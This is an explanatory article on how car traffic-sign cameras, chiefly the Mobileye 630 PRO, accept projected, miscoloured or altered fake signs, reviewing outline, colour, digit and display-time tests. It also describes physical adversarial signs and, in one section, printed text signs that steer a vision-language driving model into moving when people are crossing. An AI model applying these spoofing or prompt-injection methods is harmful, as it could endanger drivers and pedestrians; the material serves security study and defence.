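# How shape, colour, size and display time affect whether a car's camera accepts a fake traffic sign

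## How a car reads a traffic sign, and how the main tests were run

Traffic-sign recognition finds signs in a car's camera images and reports their meaning, usually by showing a small speed-limit symbol in front of the driver. It is part of the car's driver-assistance system, which warns the driver or partly controls the car while a person remains responsible for driving. Traffic-sign recognition can miss a sign that is there or report one that is not. False reports sometimes happen by accident and sometimes because somebody has presented a spoofed sign, an image or object that the camera may misidentify as a valid traffic sign.

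A genuine speed-limit sign has many visible properties, or cues, such as a round outline, a red ring, a standard size, and a continuous presence at the roadside as the car approaches. A recognition system might use all of these cues or only a few, and a spoofed sign needs to match only the ones the system uses. From 2019 onwards, researchers at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel tried to find out which cues matter, mainly by testing the Mobileye 630 PRO, a camera unit that can be added to an existing car. They considered a spoofed sign accepted if the system reported it as real, either on its display or through the car's behaviour.

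### From camera image to dashboard symbol

The camera sits behind the windscreen and records a sequence of still images, or frames. At 30 frames a second, a common video rate, a car going 25 km/h moves about 23 cm from one frame to the next. A roadside sign therefore appears in many frames, slightly larger each time.

A detector finds regions of each frame that might contain a sign. A classifier then identifies the sign, typically by scoring the region against a fixed list of sign types and taking the best match if its score clears some minimum. Some designs do both jobs in a single network, but the distinction is still useful because a fake sign has to pass both detection and classification.

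Glare or motion blur can produce a brief false reading, so designers commonly require the same reading in several frames before the system reports it. This filters out random errors. If false readings occurred independently in one frame out of a hundred, three in a row would occur about once in a million. The check does little against a fake sign that stays in view, because the sign looks much the same in every frame and whatever led the classifier to accept it once will probably do so again. It also sets a minimum display time, since the image has to last long enough to appear in the required number of frames. The Ben-Gurion papers do not describe how the 630 PRO handles this step.

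Finally, the system shows a symbol, sounds a warning or passes the speed limit to the car's controls. Some cars also compare the camera's reading with a digital map.

*bAdvertisement* (Nassi, Shams and colleagues, 2022) recounts how early developers programmed by hand the features that a vision system should look for, and how neural networks that extract features from raw training data later replaced that approach. Because nobody programs a trained network to look for a particular feature, such as a red ring, even its developers may need experiments to learn which cues it relies on.

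### Warnings, speed control and the EU rule

Driving automation has six levels, from Level 0, where the driver controls everything and receives only alerts, to Level 5, where the car drives itself. *MobilBye* (Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues, 2019), the first paper on the tests, puts the 630 PRO at Level 0. The device consists of a camera below the rear-view mirror and a small display. It reads signs and warns of lane departures and likely collisions, but it cannot steer, brake or accelerate. A fake sign can therefore make it show the driver a wrong number, and any harm depends on how the driver responds.

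Cars with more automation can act on the error. In *bAdvertisement*, Nassi and colleagues expect a false notification or alarm in cars below Level 2, and possibly sudden braking or swerving in cars at Level 2 or above. They cite a Tesla that slowed to a stop because it mistook a Burger King sign for a stop sign, with no attacker involved. This division is slightly too simple, since Level 1 includes adaptive cruise control, which changes the car's speed by itself.

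European law requires new cars to have intelligent speed assistance, a system that tells the driver the current speed limit and discourages speeding. The requirement applies to new vehicle types from July 2022 and to all new cars sold from July 2024, according to the European Commission's *Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) set to become mandatory across Europe*. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets the technical requirements. Every system must display the limit, which it may determine from road signs, infrastructure signals, map data or a combination of these. It must also either warn a speeding driver or try to hold the car to the limit.

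With the speed control option, a misread sign can change the car's speed. The system must start to intervene within 1.5 seconds of the car exceeding the limit it has determined. It reduces engine power, and in passenger cars and vans it may also use the brakes, with a deceleration of at most 3.0 m/s². At that maximum, a car would take about 5.6 seconds to slow from 90 to 30 km/h, which is firm braking but well short of an emergency stop. The driver can override the system by pressing the accelerator harder, and can switch it off until the next start. A falsely low limit can slow the car, but a falsely high one only removes a warning or raises the speed cap, because the rule does not require the car to speed up to the limit.

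The approval tests check whether a system reads genuine signs. The signs must be undamaged, of standard design and size, and in unobstructed view for at least 1.0 second. The system must show the correct speed limit no later than 2.0 seconds after the car passes the sign. On a separate drive of up to 400 km on public roads, it must show the correct limit for at least 90% of the distance. None of these tests includes a sign of the wrong outline, colour or size, so a system can be approved without anyone checking that it rejects such signs.

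One provision even makes fake signs harder to reject. The car's map must not include the positions of the numerical test signs at the start, because the European Commission wants systems to recognise temporary signs at roadworks. A system that relies on its camera for this has to report some signs missing from its map, so it cannot treat every unlisted sign as a fake.

Approved systems still misread genuine signs fairly often. Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* describes a study in which Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, drove three current models for a little over 4,500 miles. Thatcham compared the official distance-based score with the share of limit changes that each car displayed correctly. The MG ZS scored 91.3% by distance and 74.3% by limit change, the Tesla Model Y nearly 98% and 82.6%, and the BMW i5 98.39% and 90.3%.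 The distance scores are higher because a long stretch at one correctly displayed limit adds many miles but only one limit change. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* adds that all the cars sometimes displayed limits that are not legal in the UK, such as 5 and 100 mph. According to ETSC (2026), a European road-safety organisation, the EU has scheduled a review of its vehicle safety standards for 2027, which could change the test rules.

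### The set-up of the Mobileye tests

The Ben-Gurion group used projected signs, a type of phantom, which is a spoofed object with no depth. A portable projector on a tripod cast a sign onto the centre of a white screen about 2.5 m away. The researchers drove a Renault Captur fitted with the 630 PRO straight towards the screen at about 25 km/h (roughly 7 m per second). At 50 km/h, the camera would capture half as many frames over the same stretch of road, so a result at the test speed may not hold in faster traffic.

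Within this arrangement Nassi and colleagues changed one property of the sign or its surroundings at a time.

| Property varied | What the researchers did | Repetition they report |
|---|---|---|
| Diameter | Projected five sizes and measured the distance at which the device reported the sign | Average and range for each size, no number of drives |
| Colour | Projected the true colours first, then other colour schemes | None stated |
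| Outline | Put a speed-limit sign into seven shapes other than a circle | None stated, result recorded as detected or not |
| Number | Projected 21 speed values, chosen to include ones that real signs do not use | One result for each value |
| Display time | Looked for the shortest projection that still worked | "A few experiments" |
| Ambient light | Drove at different times of day | 20 drives for every hour |

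Only the ambient-light test has both a number of drives and a success rate. For the other properties, it is hard to say whether "accepted" means every time, usually, or at least once. This gap is especially serious for the display-time result, because a threshold means little without its success rate.

There are also fewer separate sets of measurements than papers. *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera Using a Projector*, a 2021 workshop paper by Nassi, Nassi and colleagues, reports the same set-up and figures as *MobilBye*, so the two are best counted as one set. In its street demonstration, a drone carried the projector, and the device displayed a projected 90 km/h sign as the limit on a city road where the real limit was 30 km/h. *bAdvertisement* describes a colour test on a closed road with the same model of device and car. That test gives some further support to the colour finding, but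 it cannot show whether the finding applies only to the 630 PRO.

### Ambient light and the weakness of a projector

In the ambient-light test, a drive counted as a success if the device recognised the projected sign. Nassi and colleagues concluded that a spoofed sign could succeed at any hour, with the best results in the evening and at night. They plot the success rates in a graph but give no percentages in the text. *Signs from above*, an Ars Technica article on the research, says the graph runs roughly from twilight to noon on a cloudy day, and that attempts were reasonably likely to succeed even in fairly bright conditions. If that description is right, the graph does not cover direct sunshine, so it does not fully support the conclusion that a spoofed sign could succeed at any hour.

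Twenty drives also give only a rough estimate of how often the car accepts a sign. If it accepted the sign on 10 of 20 drives, the true rate could be anywhere between about 30% and 70%. A small difference between neighbouring hours could therefore easily be chance, though a large one between noon and night is believable.

The trend itself is what optics would predict. A projector can only add light to a surface. The black parts of a projected sign are as bright as the ambient light leaves them, and the white parts are as bright as the ambient light and the projector's light together. If A is the ambient light falling on the screen and P is the light from the projector, the contrast between white and black is

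(A + P) / A

If P is 500 lux (a unit of light falling on a surface), a figure chosen only for illustration, the contrast at dusk, with A at 10 lux, is 51 to 1. On a dull day, with A at 2,000 lux, it is 1.25 to 1, and the digits are pale grey on slightly darker grey. A painted sign keeps about the same contrast as the light changes, because its black and white areas each reflect a fixed share of the light that reaches them.

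This weakness affects how to interpret every other test, because *MobilBye* does not state the light level for any of them. Acceptances are still fairly reliable, since a device that accepted a washed-out image would probably have accepted a crisp one too. Rejections are more doubtful, since the device may have rejected a sign because the image was faint and not because the cue was wrong. The outline test is partly protected because round signs worked in the same general set-up, although the comparison is only fair if the light was similar. The smallest accepted diameter and the shortest accepted display time are less reliable, because both mark the point where acceptance stopped for one projector in unrecorded light. Nassi and colleagues note that a better projector might achieve a higher success rate. Ambient light also mixes into each projected colour and makes it paler, so the camera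 received a different colour from the one in the image file.

### What a black-box test can show

The researchers had no access to the 630 PRO's software, so they ran a black-box test, presenting signs and watching the display. In most earlier work on fooling sign recognition, researchers trained their own models and used full knowledge of the internals to find inputs that misled those models. *MobilBye* points out that those studies did not show that a product on sale would fail in the same way. A black-box test shows directly whether a product fails, but explains little about why.

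Watching a car's display can show that the device does not strictly require a certain cue. One well-documented acceptance of a sign without that cue is enough. A rejection is less informative, because the display stays blank whether the detector misses the sign, the classifier finds no match, or the reading does not persist over enough frames. An observer in the driver's seat cannot tell which of these happened.

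The colour test by Nassi and colleagues shows that the wrong colours they tried did not prevent acceptance. This is weaker than their conclusion that the sensor "only considers the shape of a sign" when it classifies the content. Suppose a classifier accepts any sign scoring above 0.70, a perfect sign scores 0.95, and wrong colours lower the score by 0.15. The miscoloured sign scores 0.80 and passes. Colour affected the score, but the display looks the same as it would if the classifier ignored colour. The effect might appear only when the sign was also small or dim and the score was already close to the cut-off. Finding it would take tests that vary two properties together, and the published tests vary only one at a time.

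Mobileye's response lends the measurements some support, because nothing in Ars Technica's article suggests that the company doubted what its device had done. The senior executives interviewed disputed only what the device ought to do. In their view, the system had seen an image of a street sign and accepted it, which was not a flaw. They objected to the word "spoofing", which they reserved for inputs that a human would not be expected to recognise as an attack. They also said that the same level of image recognition would be sufficient in semi-autonomous vehicles, where other inputs such as GPS could offset bad visual data.

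These results may not apply to other cars. The 630 PRO is one product, and a trained network's behaviour can change with new training data or a software update. Even on genuine signs, the three cars in Thatcham's study differed by 16 percentage points in how often they displayed a new limit correctly, so there is little reason to expect different makes to respond alike to fake ones.

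## Shape: wrong outlines and impossible numbers

Nassi and colleagues concluded that the 630 PRO relies only on a sign's shape, but they did not distinguish between at least three things "shape" can mean for a speed-limit sign. The first is the outline, which is a circle in Europe and Israel and an upright rectangle in the United States. The second is the shape of the digits, which is the only difference between a 60 and an 80. The third is the layout, which is two or three upright digits centred inside a ring. A recognition system could require one of these to be correct but tolerate errors in another. The Ben-Gurion tests never changed the layout alone.

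### Seven wrong outlines

To test outlines, Nassi and colleagues redrew a speed-limit sign as a triangle, a rectangle, a pentagon, a hexagon, a star, an arrow and a random polygon. The device reported none of them. This is the clearest rejection in the set of tests, and it shows that a projected number alone was not enough for the device to report a sign.

The researchers don't report how many drives they made, so it is harder to say how reliably the device rejects wrong outlines. If they tested each of the seven outlines once, and the device would accept such signs on 30% of drives, it would still reject all seven about 8% of the time. The result rules out that the device usually accepts wrong outlines, but it may still accept them occasionally.

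All seven outlines have corners, and the roundest is the hexagon. Nobody tried an octagon, an oval or a circle with a piece missing, so the test does not show how round a sign has to be for the device to accept it. A star or an arrow also has less room in the middle than a circle. The papers do not report whether the digits stayed the same size. If they shrank, the device may have rejected some signs because it could not read the number.

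### How a circle detector works

There is a simple mechanism that would produce this result. Many sign detectors of the 2000s looked for circles by a method called voting, which needs no colour and no knowledge of what is written on the sign. In 2004, Loy and Barnes, in *Fast Shape-based Road Sign Detection for a Driver Assistance System*, set out the procedure for circles and extended it to other shapes. For a circle it runs as follows:

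1. The program takes a greyscale image and calculates the gradient at each pixel, meaning the direction in which brightness changes fastest and how strong the change is. It discards weak gradients, which leaves mostly edges.
2. It picks a radius r to search for. Each edge pixel then votes for the point that lies r pixels away along its gradient. On a circle, the gradient points straight at the centre or straight away from it, depending on whether the sign is lighter or darker than the background, so each pixel votes in both directions.
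3. The program adds up the votes at every point. If the image contains a circle of radius r, the votes from all around its edge pile up at the centre.
4. It repeats this for other radii. A high pile of votes gives both the position and the size of a likely sign.

A straight edge spoils the pile. All the pixels along one side of a polygon have parallel gradients, so their votes land in a line as long as the side itself. Loy and Barnes define the radius of a regular polygon as the distance from its centre to the middle of a side. For a polygon with n sides, the line of votes then extends on each side of the centre by

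w = r tan(π/n)

Only the pixels near the middle of each side vote for the centre. The table shows this for a radius of 20 pixels, counting votes that land within 2 pixels of the centre and assuming perfectly sharp edges.

| Outline | Spread of votes, w (pixels) | Votes near the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 34.6 | 12 |
| Square | 20.0 | 16 |
| Pentagon | 14.5 | 20 |
| Hexagon | 11.5 | 24 |
| Octagon | 8.3 | 32 |
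| Circle | 0 | about 126 |

If the program required half of the votes that a full circle would produce, it would reject every polygon in the table by a wide margin. An oblong scores lower than a square because its long and short sides lie at different distances from the centre. The votes from the sides of a star or an arrow mostly fall in different places. All seven outlines in the Ben-Gurion test would fail, whatever number was on them.

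The margin depends on how large the sign appears in the image. At a radius of 6 pixels, a hexagon gets 24 votes near its centre and a circle gets only 38, so the hexagon would pass the same test. This is a limited problem because a sign that small is usually unreadable, and the difference in votes grows as the car gets closer.

Voting can also find polygons. Loy and Barnes made each edge pixel vote for a line of possible centres, whose length depended on the target shape, and found about 95% or more of the triangular, square and octagonal signs in 45 still images. Houben (2011), in *A single target voting scheme for traffic sign detection*, built a version that also accepts upright ellipses, which is useful because a round sign looks oval from an angle. So a detector that rejects hexagons does so because it is set to look for circles, and rejecting rectangles would be a fault in an American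 car, where speed-limit signs are rectangular. Moutarde, Bargeton and colleagues (2007), some of whom worked for the car-parts maker Valeo, used a circle detector for European speed-limit signs and replaced it with a rectangle detector for American ones.

The method that the 630 PRO uses is unknown, but a Mobileye patent, *Detecting and recognizing traffic signs* (Stein, Shachar and colleagues, 2011), shows that the company had considered circle detection. It describes a quick check for edges where the sides of a square would be, then one for the diagonals of an octagon, and finally a Hough transform, the general name for detection by voting. The search covers only plausible radii, calculated from the standard size of real signs and the camera's focal length and resolution. However, the application dates from 2007, and the patent presents this as one possible design and allows for any other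 known detection method.

A trained network with no circle-finding step could also reject all seven outlines. Its training images would show speed limits in circles and warnings in triangles, so it could learn that a number in a triangle is not a speed limit. Testing ovals and polygons with more sides would show how close to a circle an outline must be for the camera to accept it, but the results might not distinguish a voting detector from a well-trained network.

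### Twenty-one speed values

In the number test the sign kept its normal form and only the speed value changed. Nassi and colleagues report these results:

| Projected value | Value on the display |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9 | None |
| 5 | 5 |
| 27, 43 | None |
| 69 | 60 |
| 71 | 70 |
| 88 | 80 |
| 150, 160, 170, 200 | None |
| 180, 190 | 110 |

In the paper's table, the device ignored 15 of the 21 values (71%), read one value, 5, correctly, and misread the other five as different numbers. These results mostly contradict the paper's conclusion that the system does not ignore incorrect speed limits but classifies them as similar signs. A fairer conclusion is that the device ignores most impossible speed limits but sometimes replaces one with a possible limit.

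Those five errors are still informative. They also matter to the driver, who would find a sign reading 69 odd but not a 60 on the dashboard.

The errors suggest that the device compares images, looking for the known sign that the projected one most resembles. In all five errors, the displayed number has the same number of digits as the projected one, the same first digit, and either the same last digit or a zero in its place. Rounding does not seem to explain this pattern. Rounding to the nearest ten would have turned 69 into 70 and 88 into 90. Rounding down would account for all three two-digit errors, but it would also turn 27 into 20 and 43 into 40, and it could never turn 180 into 110.

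### Why a fixed list of answers produces wrong numbers

If 69 is not on the classifier's list, the classifier can only output another answer or none, however clear the camera's image is.

A neural network usually makes this choice by calculating a raw score z for each answer and converting the scores into shares that add up to 100%. The share of answer k is

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / sum of exp(z(j)) over all answers j

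Suppose the list has four limits, 60, 70, 80 and 90, and a sign reading 88 gets raw scores of 3, 1, 5 and 3. The share for 80 is 78%, which looks like a confident answer. If a much stranger sign scores 4 points lower on every limit (−1, −3, 1 and −1), the share for 80 is still 78%, because the formula depends only on the differences between scores. A high share therefore means only that 80 fits better than the other limits on the list, even if it fits badly.

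Designers can deal with this by adding a "none of these" answer or requiring a minimum raw score. The 15 blanks suggest that the 630 PRO has some such safeguard. Those signs had a normal outline, so a circle detector should have found them, and a later step probably rejected them. The safeguard evidently has gaps, and it is not clear why 180 and 190 get through when 170 and 200 do not. To a human, 180 also looks more like 130 or 100 than like 110. Each value has only one recorded result, so some of these may be borderline cases that would come out differently on another drive.

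The Mobileye patent describes a classifier that would make the same general type of error. In Stein and colleagues' example, the system first sorts circular signs into broad groups and discards candidates that are not signs. It then counts the digits, compares the sign with training images for every possible limit with that number of digits, two or three, and picks the limit with the highest score. This would explain why no error changed the number of digits. The example has no branch for one-digit limits, which fits the nine blanks for one-digit numbers but not the 5 that the device read correctly. At the least, the device's list of limits differs from the patent's.

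An alternative is to read each digit separately. Moutarde and colleagues built a system that cut the digits out of the sign's image and passed each one to a small neural network trained to recognise the digits 0 to 9. Such a system could read 69, and its designer could make it reject that reading because no such limit exists. In about 150 minutes of video from French roads, the system read 250 of 281 speed-limit signs correctly, missed 29 and misread 2. It reported no signs that were not there. All the signs were genuine, so the trial shows that reading by digits is accurate in normal use but gives little evidence of how it would handle a deliberate fake.

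### Altered digits on real signs

The Ben-Gurion test used wrong but cleanly drawn numbers. Other researchers kept a real speed limit on the sign and altered its appearance slightly, which tests how much a digit can change before the classifier's output changes.

In the best-known example, *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), the security company McAfee tested a 2016 Tesla Model S and a 2016 Model X, both with an older Mobileye camera system based on the EyeQ3 chip. The researchers began with several stickers, designed with the help of their own classifier, and removed them one at a time. One small piece of tape on a digit was enough to make the camera read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph. McAfee reports that many people who saw the sign did not realise it had been altered.

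The error is consistent with a system that chooses from a fixed list of speed limits. The tape made the 3 look somewhat more like an 8, and 85 is a real, though rare, limit in the United States. The sign's outline and layout were normal, so neither would have caused a detector to reject it. The car's cruise control then accepted 85 as its target speed. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* states that both cars sped up by 50 mph, but McAfee reported only that the car began to accelerate towards 85 and that the driver braked well before it got there. The effect also seemed to require the driver to switch on cruise control in a particular way.

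It is uncertain how far this applies to newer cameras. McAfee tried a 2020 vehicle with what was then Mobileye's latest camera and did not see the same error, but describes that testing as very limited. Fortune (2020) reports the finding without that warning. McAfee's result is some evidence of improvement, but one altered sign does not show that the newer camera would read every altered digit correctly.

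In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at Harman, a car-electronics company, ran a more systematic test on the built-in sign recognition of a production car, which they do not name. They used their own classifiers to calculate faint patterns that would make a speed-limit sign more likely to be misread. They kept the patterns to shades of grey so that they would look like dirt or wear, and a person could still read the original number. They then printed the most promising signs at full size, drove past them on a test track at 30 to 70 km/h, and recorded how the car read them.

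The car either displayed the true limit, displayed the false limit, displayed nothing, or stopped recognising signs for about a minute. Morgulis and colleagues counted a sign as successful if the car displayed the false limit or stopped recognising signs. They had expected less than 5% of the printed signs to succeed, but about 40% did, and the car nearly always reacted to each of these the same way on every lap.

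The 40% applies only to heavily selected signs. The team generated about 1,500 designs, showed them to a separate classifier on a television screen, kept about 100 that misled it from nearly every angle, and then chose the final set by hand. The figure also combines false limits with freezes, which do not count as acceptance in this reference. Still, the test shows that a pattern calculated on one classifier can mislead a commercial system whose design the researchers knew nothing about. The errors were also consistent from lap to lap, so comparing several frames would not have filtered them out.

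Neither McAfee nor Morgulis and colleagues changed the sign's outline, so their results are compatible with the seven rejections on the 630 PRO. A system can accept only round signs, or only rectangular ones, and still be easy to fool about what is written inside them.

### Shape against texture

If the sign reader is a trained network, it may not use shape the way people do. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this on networks that recognise everyday objects, using pictures in which shape and texture disagreed, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. Standard networks tended to go by the texture and classify such a picture as an elephant. Networks trained on images in which texture was no longer a useful guide relied more on shape and coped better with many kinds of image distortion.

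This does not apply directly to traffic signs. Animals differ in fur and skin, but a 60 sign and an 80 sign have the same surface, so a network can tell them apart only by the shape of the first digit. A network trained on speed limits therefore has to use at least some shape.

The part of the finding that does carry over is that a network can do well by combining small local patterns without checking how they fit together. On a sign, these could be a stretch of red edge next to white, or the closed loop of an 8. Such a network might accept a hexagon, since each small piece of its border looks much like a piece of a large circle. The 630 PRO rejected the hexagon, which is mild evidence that it somehow checks the whole outline. The effect of McAfee's tape is what one would expect if a network identifies a digit by a few local strokes.

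Even a strict outline check helps only against signs with the wrong outline. *Rogue Signs* (2018) describes road tests of a system that combined a shape-based detector with a neural-network classifier. The researchers printed logos and custom-made signs designed to get a chosen answer, and drove towards them at about 10 mph. Counting only the frames in which the detector found a sign, the classifier gave the chosen answer in 57% for the logos and 95% for the custom signs. There were only two examples of each type, but the results show that once something other than a traffic sign gets past the detector, the classifier is likely to call it one, because it has only traffic signs on its list.

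### Signs that a driving model reads as text

Some experimental driving systems use a vision-language model, a network that takes in images and text and answers in text. These systems have no fixed list of signs, and the model can read any words in view, including words that no traffic authority has put on a sign. That should help with roadworks notices and other unusual signs, but it also removes the protection of requiring a sign to have the right outline.

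Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested this with DriveLM, a research system that prompts a vision-language model with a series of questions about pictures from six cameras and then selects an action. In their scenario, the car is stopped at a crossing while people walk across, and the correct action is to brake. The researchers inserted a sign with a short written instruction into the pictures and counted how often the system selected the action they wanted. They used an automated search to find effective wording and colours, then tested the results on pictures not used in the search.

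When the system used GPT-4o, it gave the wrong answer in 82% of cases with the sign and 2% without it. With InternVL2.5, a smaller open model, the figures were 51% and 33%. The InternVL2.5 result is weak evidence of an effect, because the model was already wrong in a third of cases without the sign and both figures have an uncertainty of about 15 percentage points. On a small robotic car with printed signs, the best success rate was above 87%. Both models date from 2024 and neither was driving a production car, so the percentages are of little use for judging vehicles on sale.

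The search did not include the sign's outline, and the attack worked without imitating a traffic sign. This suggests that the attack did not need a particular outline, but confirming it would require testing the same words in different outlines. The model has no rule that an instruction must appear in a circle, so its response to the words has to depend on their content and the scene.

In two of the examples that Burbano and colleagues show, the system correctly chose to stop because people were crossing, even though a sign directed the car to go. A conventional sign reader does not compare the sign with the road in this way. But in one of these cases, the same wording succeeded after a slight change to the sign's colours.

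## Colour: why a black-and-white sign can pass

Nassi and colleagues projected a speed-limit sign in its true colours, checked that the 630 PRO recognised it, and then projected it in other colour schemes. The device accepted every version, including a black-and-white one. It rejected all seven wrong outlines, so it evidently tolerates much larger errors in colour than in outline.

The black-and-white result is the most useful, because it shows that the device can accept a speed limit without a red ring. The researchers don't say how many colour schemes or drives there were. In *bAdvertisement*, Nassi and colleagues show three signs in true colours and three in altered ones, but only as examples. They report no measurements of the colours on the screen, which ambient light would have made paler. They also don't break the results down by type of sign, so it is unclear whether the device would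 still accept a stop sign or a blue sign with its colours changed.

### What a black-and-white sign keeps

Nassi and colleagues concluded that the device considers only a sign's shape. However, a camera can find a shape only where neighbouring areas differ in brightness or colour, and a black-and-white sign still has strong differences in brightness. A common formula for converting a colour image to greyscale is

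brightness = 0.30 R + 0.59 G + 0.11 B

where R, G and B are the amounts of red, green and blue. On a scale where white is 100, pure red comes out at 30 and black at 0. A red ring on a white sign therefore becomes a dark ring on a white sign, and replacing the red with black only makes it darker. To a system that works in greyscale, the black-and-white sign is a slightly crisper copy of the real one.

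Other colours would change much more. Pure yellow comes out at 89, so a yellow ring on white would almost disappear. If the 630 PRO works in greyscale, it should have trouble recognising such a sign, even though the outline and digits are correct. If it also uses colour, it might still find the ring. The papers don't report testing a sign whose ring differs from its background in colour but hardly in brightness, so the device may accept wrong colours only when they roughly keep the original pattern of light and dark.

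### Cameras that record little colour

A black-and-white sign may pass because the car's camera doesn't record colour or its software doesn't use it. An image sensor measures only the amount of light, so an ordinary colour camera has a red, green or blue filter over each pixel. Each filter blocks much of the light, which is a disadvantage at night. According to a technical note by the chip maker Analog Devices, typical machine-vision algorithms use only light intensity, and manufacturers make monochrome sensors specifically for driver assistance.

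The same note describes a compromise known as RCCC, in which one pixel in four has a red filter and the other three are clear. Texas Instruments, another chip maker, also lists it among the formats that some driver-assistance functions need. A simplified calculation shows what such a camera can distinguish. Suppose that the red pixel measures only red light and a clear pixel measures red, green and blue equally:

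| Colour in view | Red pixel | Clear pixel | Red ÷ clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |
| Yellow | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Red | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Green | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Black | 0 | 0 | undefined |

Red stands out clearly, yellow is fairly close to white, and green and blue are identical. This broadly matches *Driver Safety and Automation*, an article by the automotive chip maker indie Semiconductor, which states that RCCC can definitively identify only red and makes yellow and white road markings harder to tell apart.

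Academic work on automotive filters finds similar weaknesses. *Optimization of automotive color filter arrays for traffic light color separation* (2020) reports that commonly used filters do not separate traffic-light colours satisfactorily. According to *Non-RGB color filter options and traffic signal detection capabilities* (2022), some newer patterns make yellow signals hard to distinguish from red ones. Many car cameras therefore record colour poorly.

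But *The GYYCy Color Filter Array* (2026) notes that all the high-sensitivity automotive patterns keep a red filter because red lights and signs are so important, and Analog Devices gives the search for red speed-limit signs as an example of its use. A camera with an RCCC sensor could therefore tell a red ring from a black one. If the 630 PRO has such a sensor, its software must be letting the black ring through. The sensor alone could explain why a black ring passes only if it were fully monochrome, and Nassi and colleagues do not identify the sensor.

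### Changing light, faded paint and electronic signs

Designers also have good reasons to make software tolerant of wrong colours. Suppose, for illustration, that a detector treats a pixel as red when its red value is at least twice its green value. A ring that measures 150 red and 50 green in daylight passes. If bluish evening light halves the red value to 75, the ratio drops to 1.5 and the detector misses a real sign. Fading has a similar effect, because a bleached red reflects more green and blue light. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues, 2026), a study of sign classifiers, found that reflections and the camera's automatic colour correction changed the recorded red of the same type of stop sign from one set of images to another.

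Greyscale avoids much of this trouble. *Modular Traffic Sign Recognition applied to on-vehicle real-time visual detection* (2009) describes a greyscale reader for American and European speed-limit signs, citing cheaper sensors and better performance in the dark. It also notes that most published systems of the time used colour. Stallkamp (2011) reports that a system of this kind by Moutarde and colleagues read 89% of American limits, about the same as its European score, so a reader can work reasonably well without colour.

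American speed limit signs are another reason for a camera to accept black and white, since the standard sign has black digits on a white background and no red. A company that sells in both America and Europe could use the same digit reader in both markets. This would explain why the camera accepts black digits on white, but not why it accepts a black ring in place of the European red one.

Many electronic signs on motorway gantries show a speed limit in white or yellow lights on a black panel, usually inside a red ring. This reverses the normal pattern of light and dark, so a system that accepted only black digits on white would miss the sign. A circle detector that works by voting can find rings of either kind, but the classifier also needs a way to handle the reversed pattern, such as training on images of electronic signs.

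This need is a plausible reason for tolerance, but it only partly fits the Mobileye result, because an electronic sign keeps its red ring and the projected black-and-white sign has none. The ring may still appear white in the image if its lights are so bright that all the camera's colour channels reach their maximum. Nassi and colleagues do not report testing an electronic sign or a projected sign with inverted colours, so there is no direct evidence that this need is why the 630 PRO accepts unusual colours.

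### Classifiers trained with and without colour

If colour were essential for reading signs, a classifier trained on greyscale images should do clearly worse than one trained on colour images. The best-known early comparison used the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which contains more than 50,000 images of 43 types of sign. Stallkamp (2012) reports that the best neural networks in the benchmark's competition were more accurate than the people who took the same test.

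*Traffic sign recognition with multi-scale convolutional networks* (Sermanet and LeCun, 2011) describes a competition entry that classified 98.97% of images correctly from small colour pictures, compared with 98.81% for people. After the first phase of the competition, a larger network reached 99.17% with greyscale pictures. Because the network had also changed, the improvement does not show that removing colour helped, and it amounts to only about 25 images in a test set of roughly 12,600. It is safer to conclude that a good classifier can read German signs about as well without colour.

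Greyscale was a normal choice for years afterwards. *CURE-TSR* (2017), a set of sign images taken in difficult conditions, used both greyscale and colour versions as baselines. Similarly, *What's color got to do with it?* (2023) found that colour gave deeper face-recognition networks no consistent advantage, although this is only an analogy because faces, unlike signs, are not colour-coded.

These comparisons show whether a network trained without colour can work without it, but not whether a network trained on colour images relies on colour. To find that out, researchers have to remove colour from the trained network's input. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) proposes this approach for general image classifiers. It removes colour by converting pictures to greyscale or disrupts it by swapping the colour channels, and it disrupts shape by shuffling or rotating patches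 of the picture. The drop in accuracy then indicates how much the network relied on each property. The Mobileye colour test is a crude version of this experiment, but its display gives only a yes-or-no result, and the researchers would need a score.

Training can reduce that reliance. Developers often enlarge a training set with altered copies of its images, and *MicronNet* (2018), a compact sign classifier, used copies with changed hue, saturation and brightness. A network trained on the same speed limit sign with red, orange and purple rings, all with the same label, gains little from learning the exact hue. Whether it would also accept a black ring depends on how strongly the developers altered the copies. This explanation has not been tested on the 630 PRO.

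In *bAdvertisement*, Nassi and colleagues show one picture in which another system, a general-purpose detector, accepted a greyish sign on a grey background. The detector worked on colour images, so a sensor that records little colour cannot explain why it accepted the sign. One picture is very little evidence of how often this happens, though.

Other trained classifiers respond strongly to colour. Kühr and colleagues placed a disc of coloured light in front of a stop sign and recorded how often a classifier misread the sign, at four distances from 5 to 20 m and three levels of brightness. Blue, cyan and magenta light caused errors in 100% of frames at every distance and brightness. Yellow light never caused errors in more than 60% of frames, and yellow, red and green caused none at 5 m. The disc covered the sign in each test, so the large differences must come mainly from the light. Brightness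 alone is an unlikely cause, because blue worked even at the lowest setting and yellow mostly failed at the highest. Only the three colours that always worked contain blue light, but the experiment does not show why that should matter.

*Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024) looked for sign designs that classifiers would still identify correctly when an attacker covered part of the sign with a misleading patch. Changing the colours of the symbols helped more than changing the symbols themselves. So colour can help classifiers tell signs apart when the signs have different colours, but present-day signs often share the same ones.

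### Which signs colour helps to separate

Traffic authorities use colour mainly to mark broad groups of signs, such as prohibitions and instructions. Colour therefore helps to distinguish between these groups, but not between signs in the same group.

| Pair of signs | Difference apart from colour | How much colour helps |
|---|---|---|
| European limits of 60 and 80 | One digit | Not at all |
| Stop and give way | Outline and wording | Little, since both are red and white |
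| German limit of 80 and end of that limit | Diagonal strokes on the end sign | A lot, since only the limit has a red ring |
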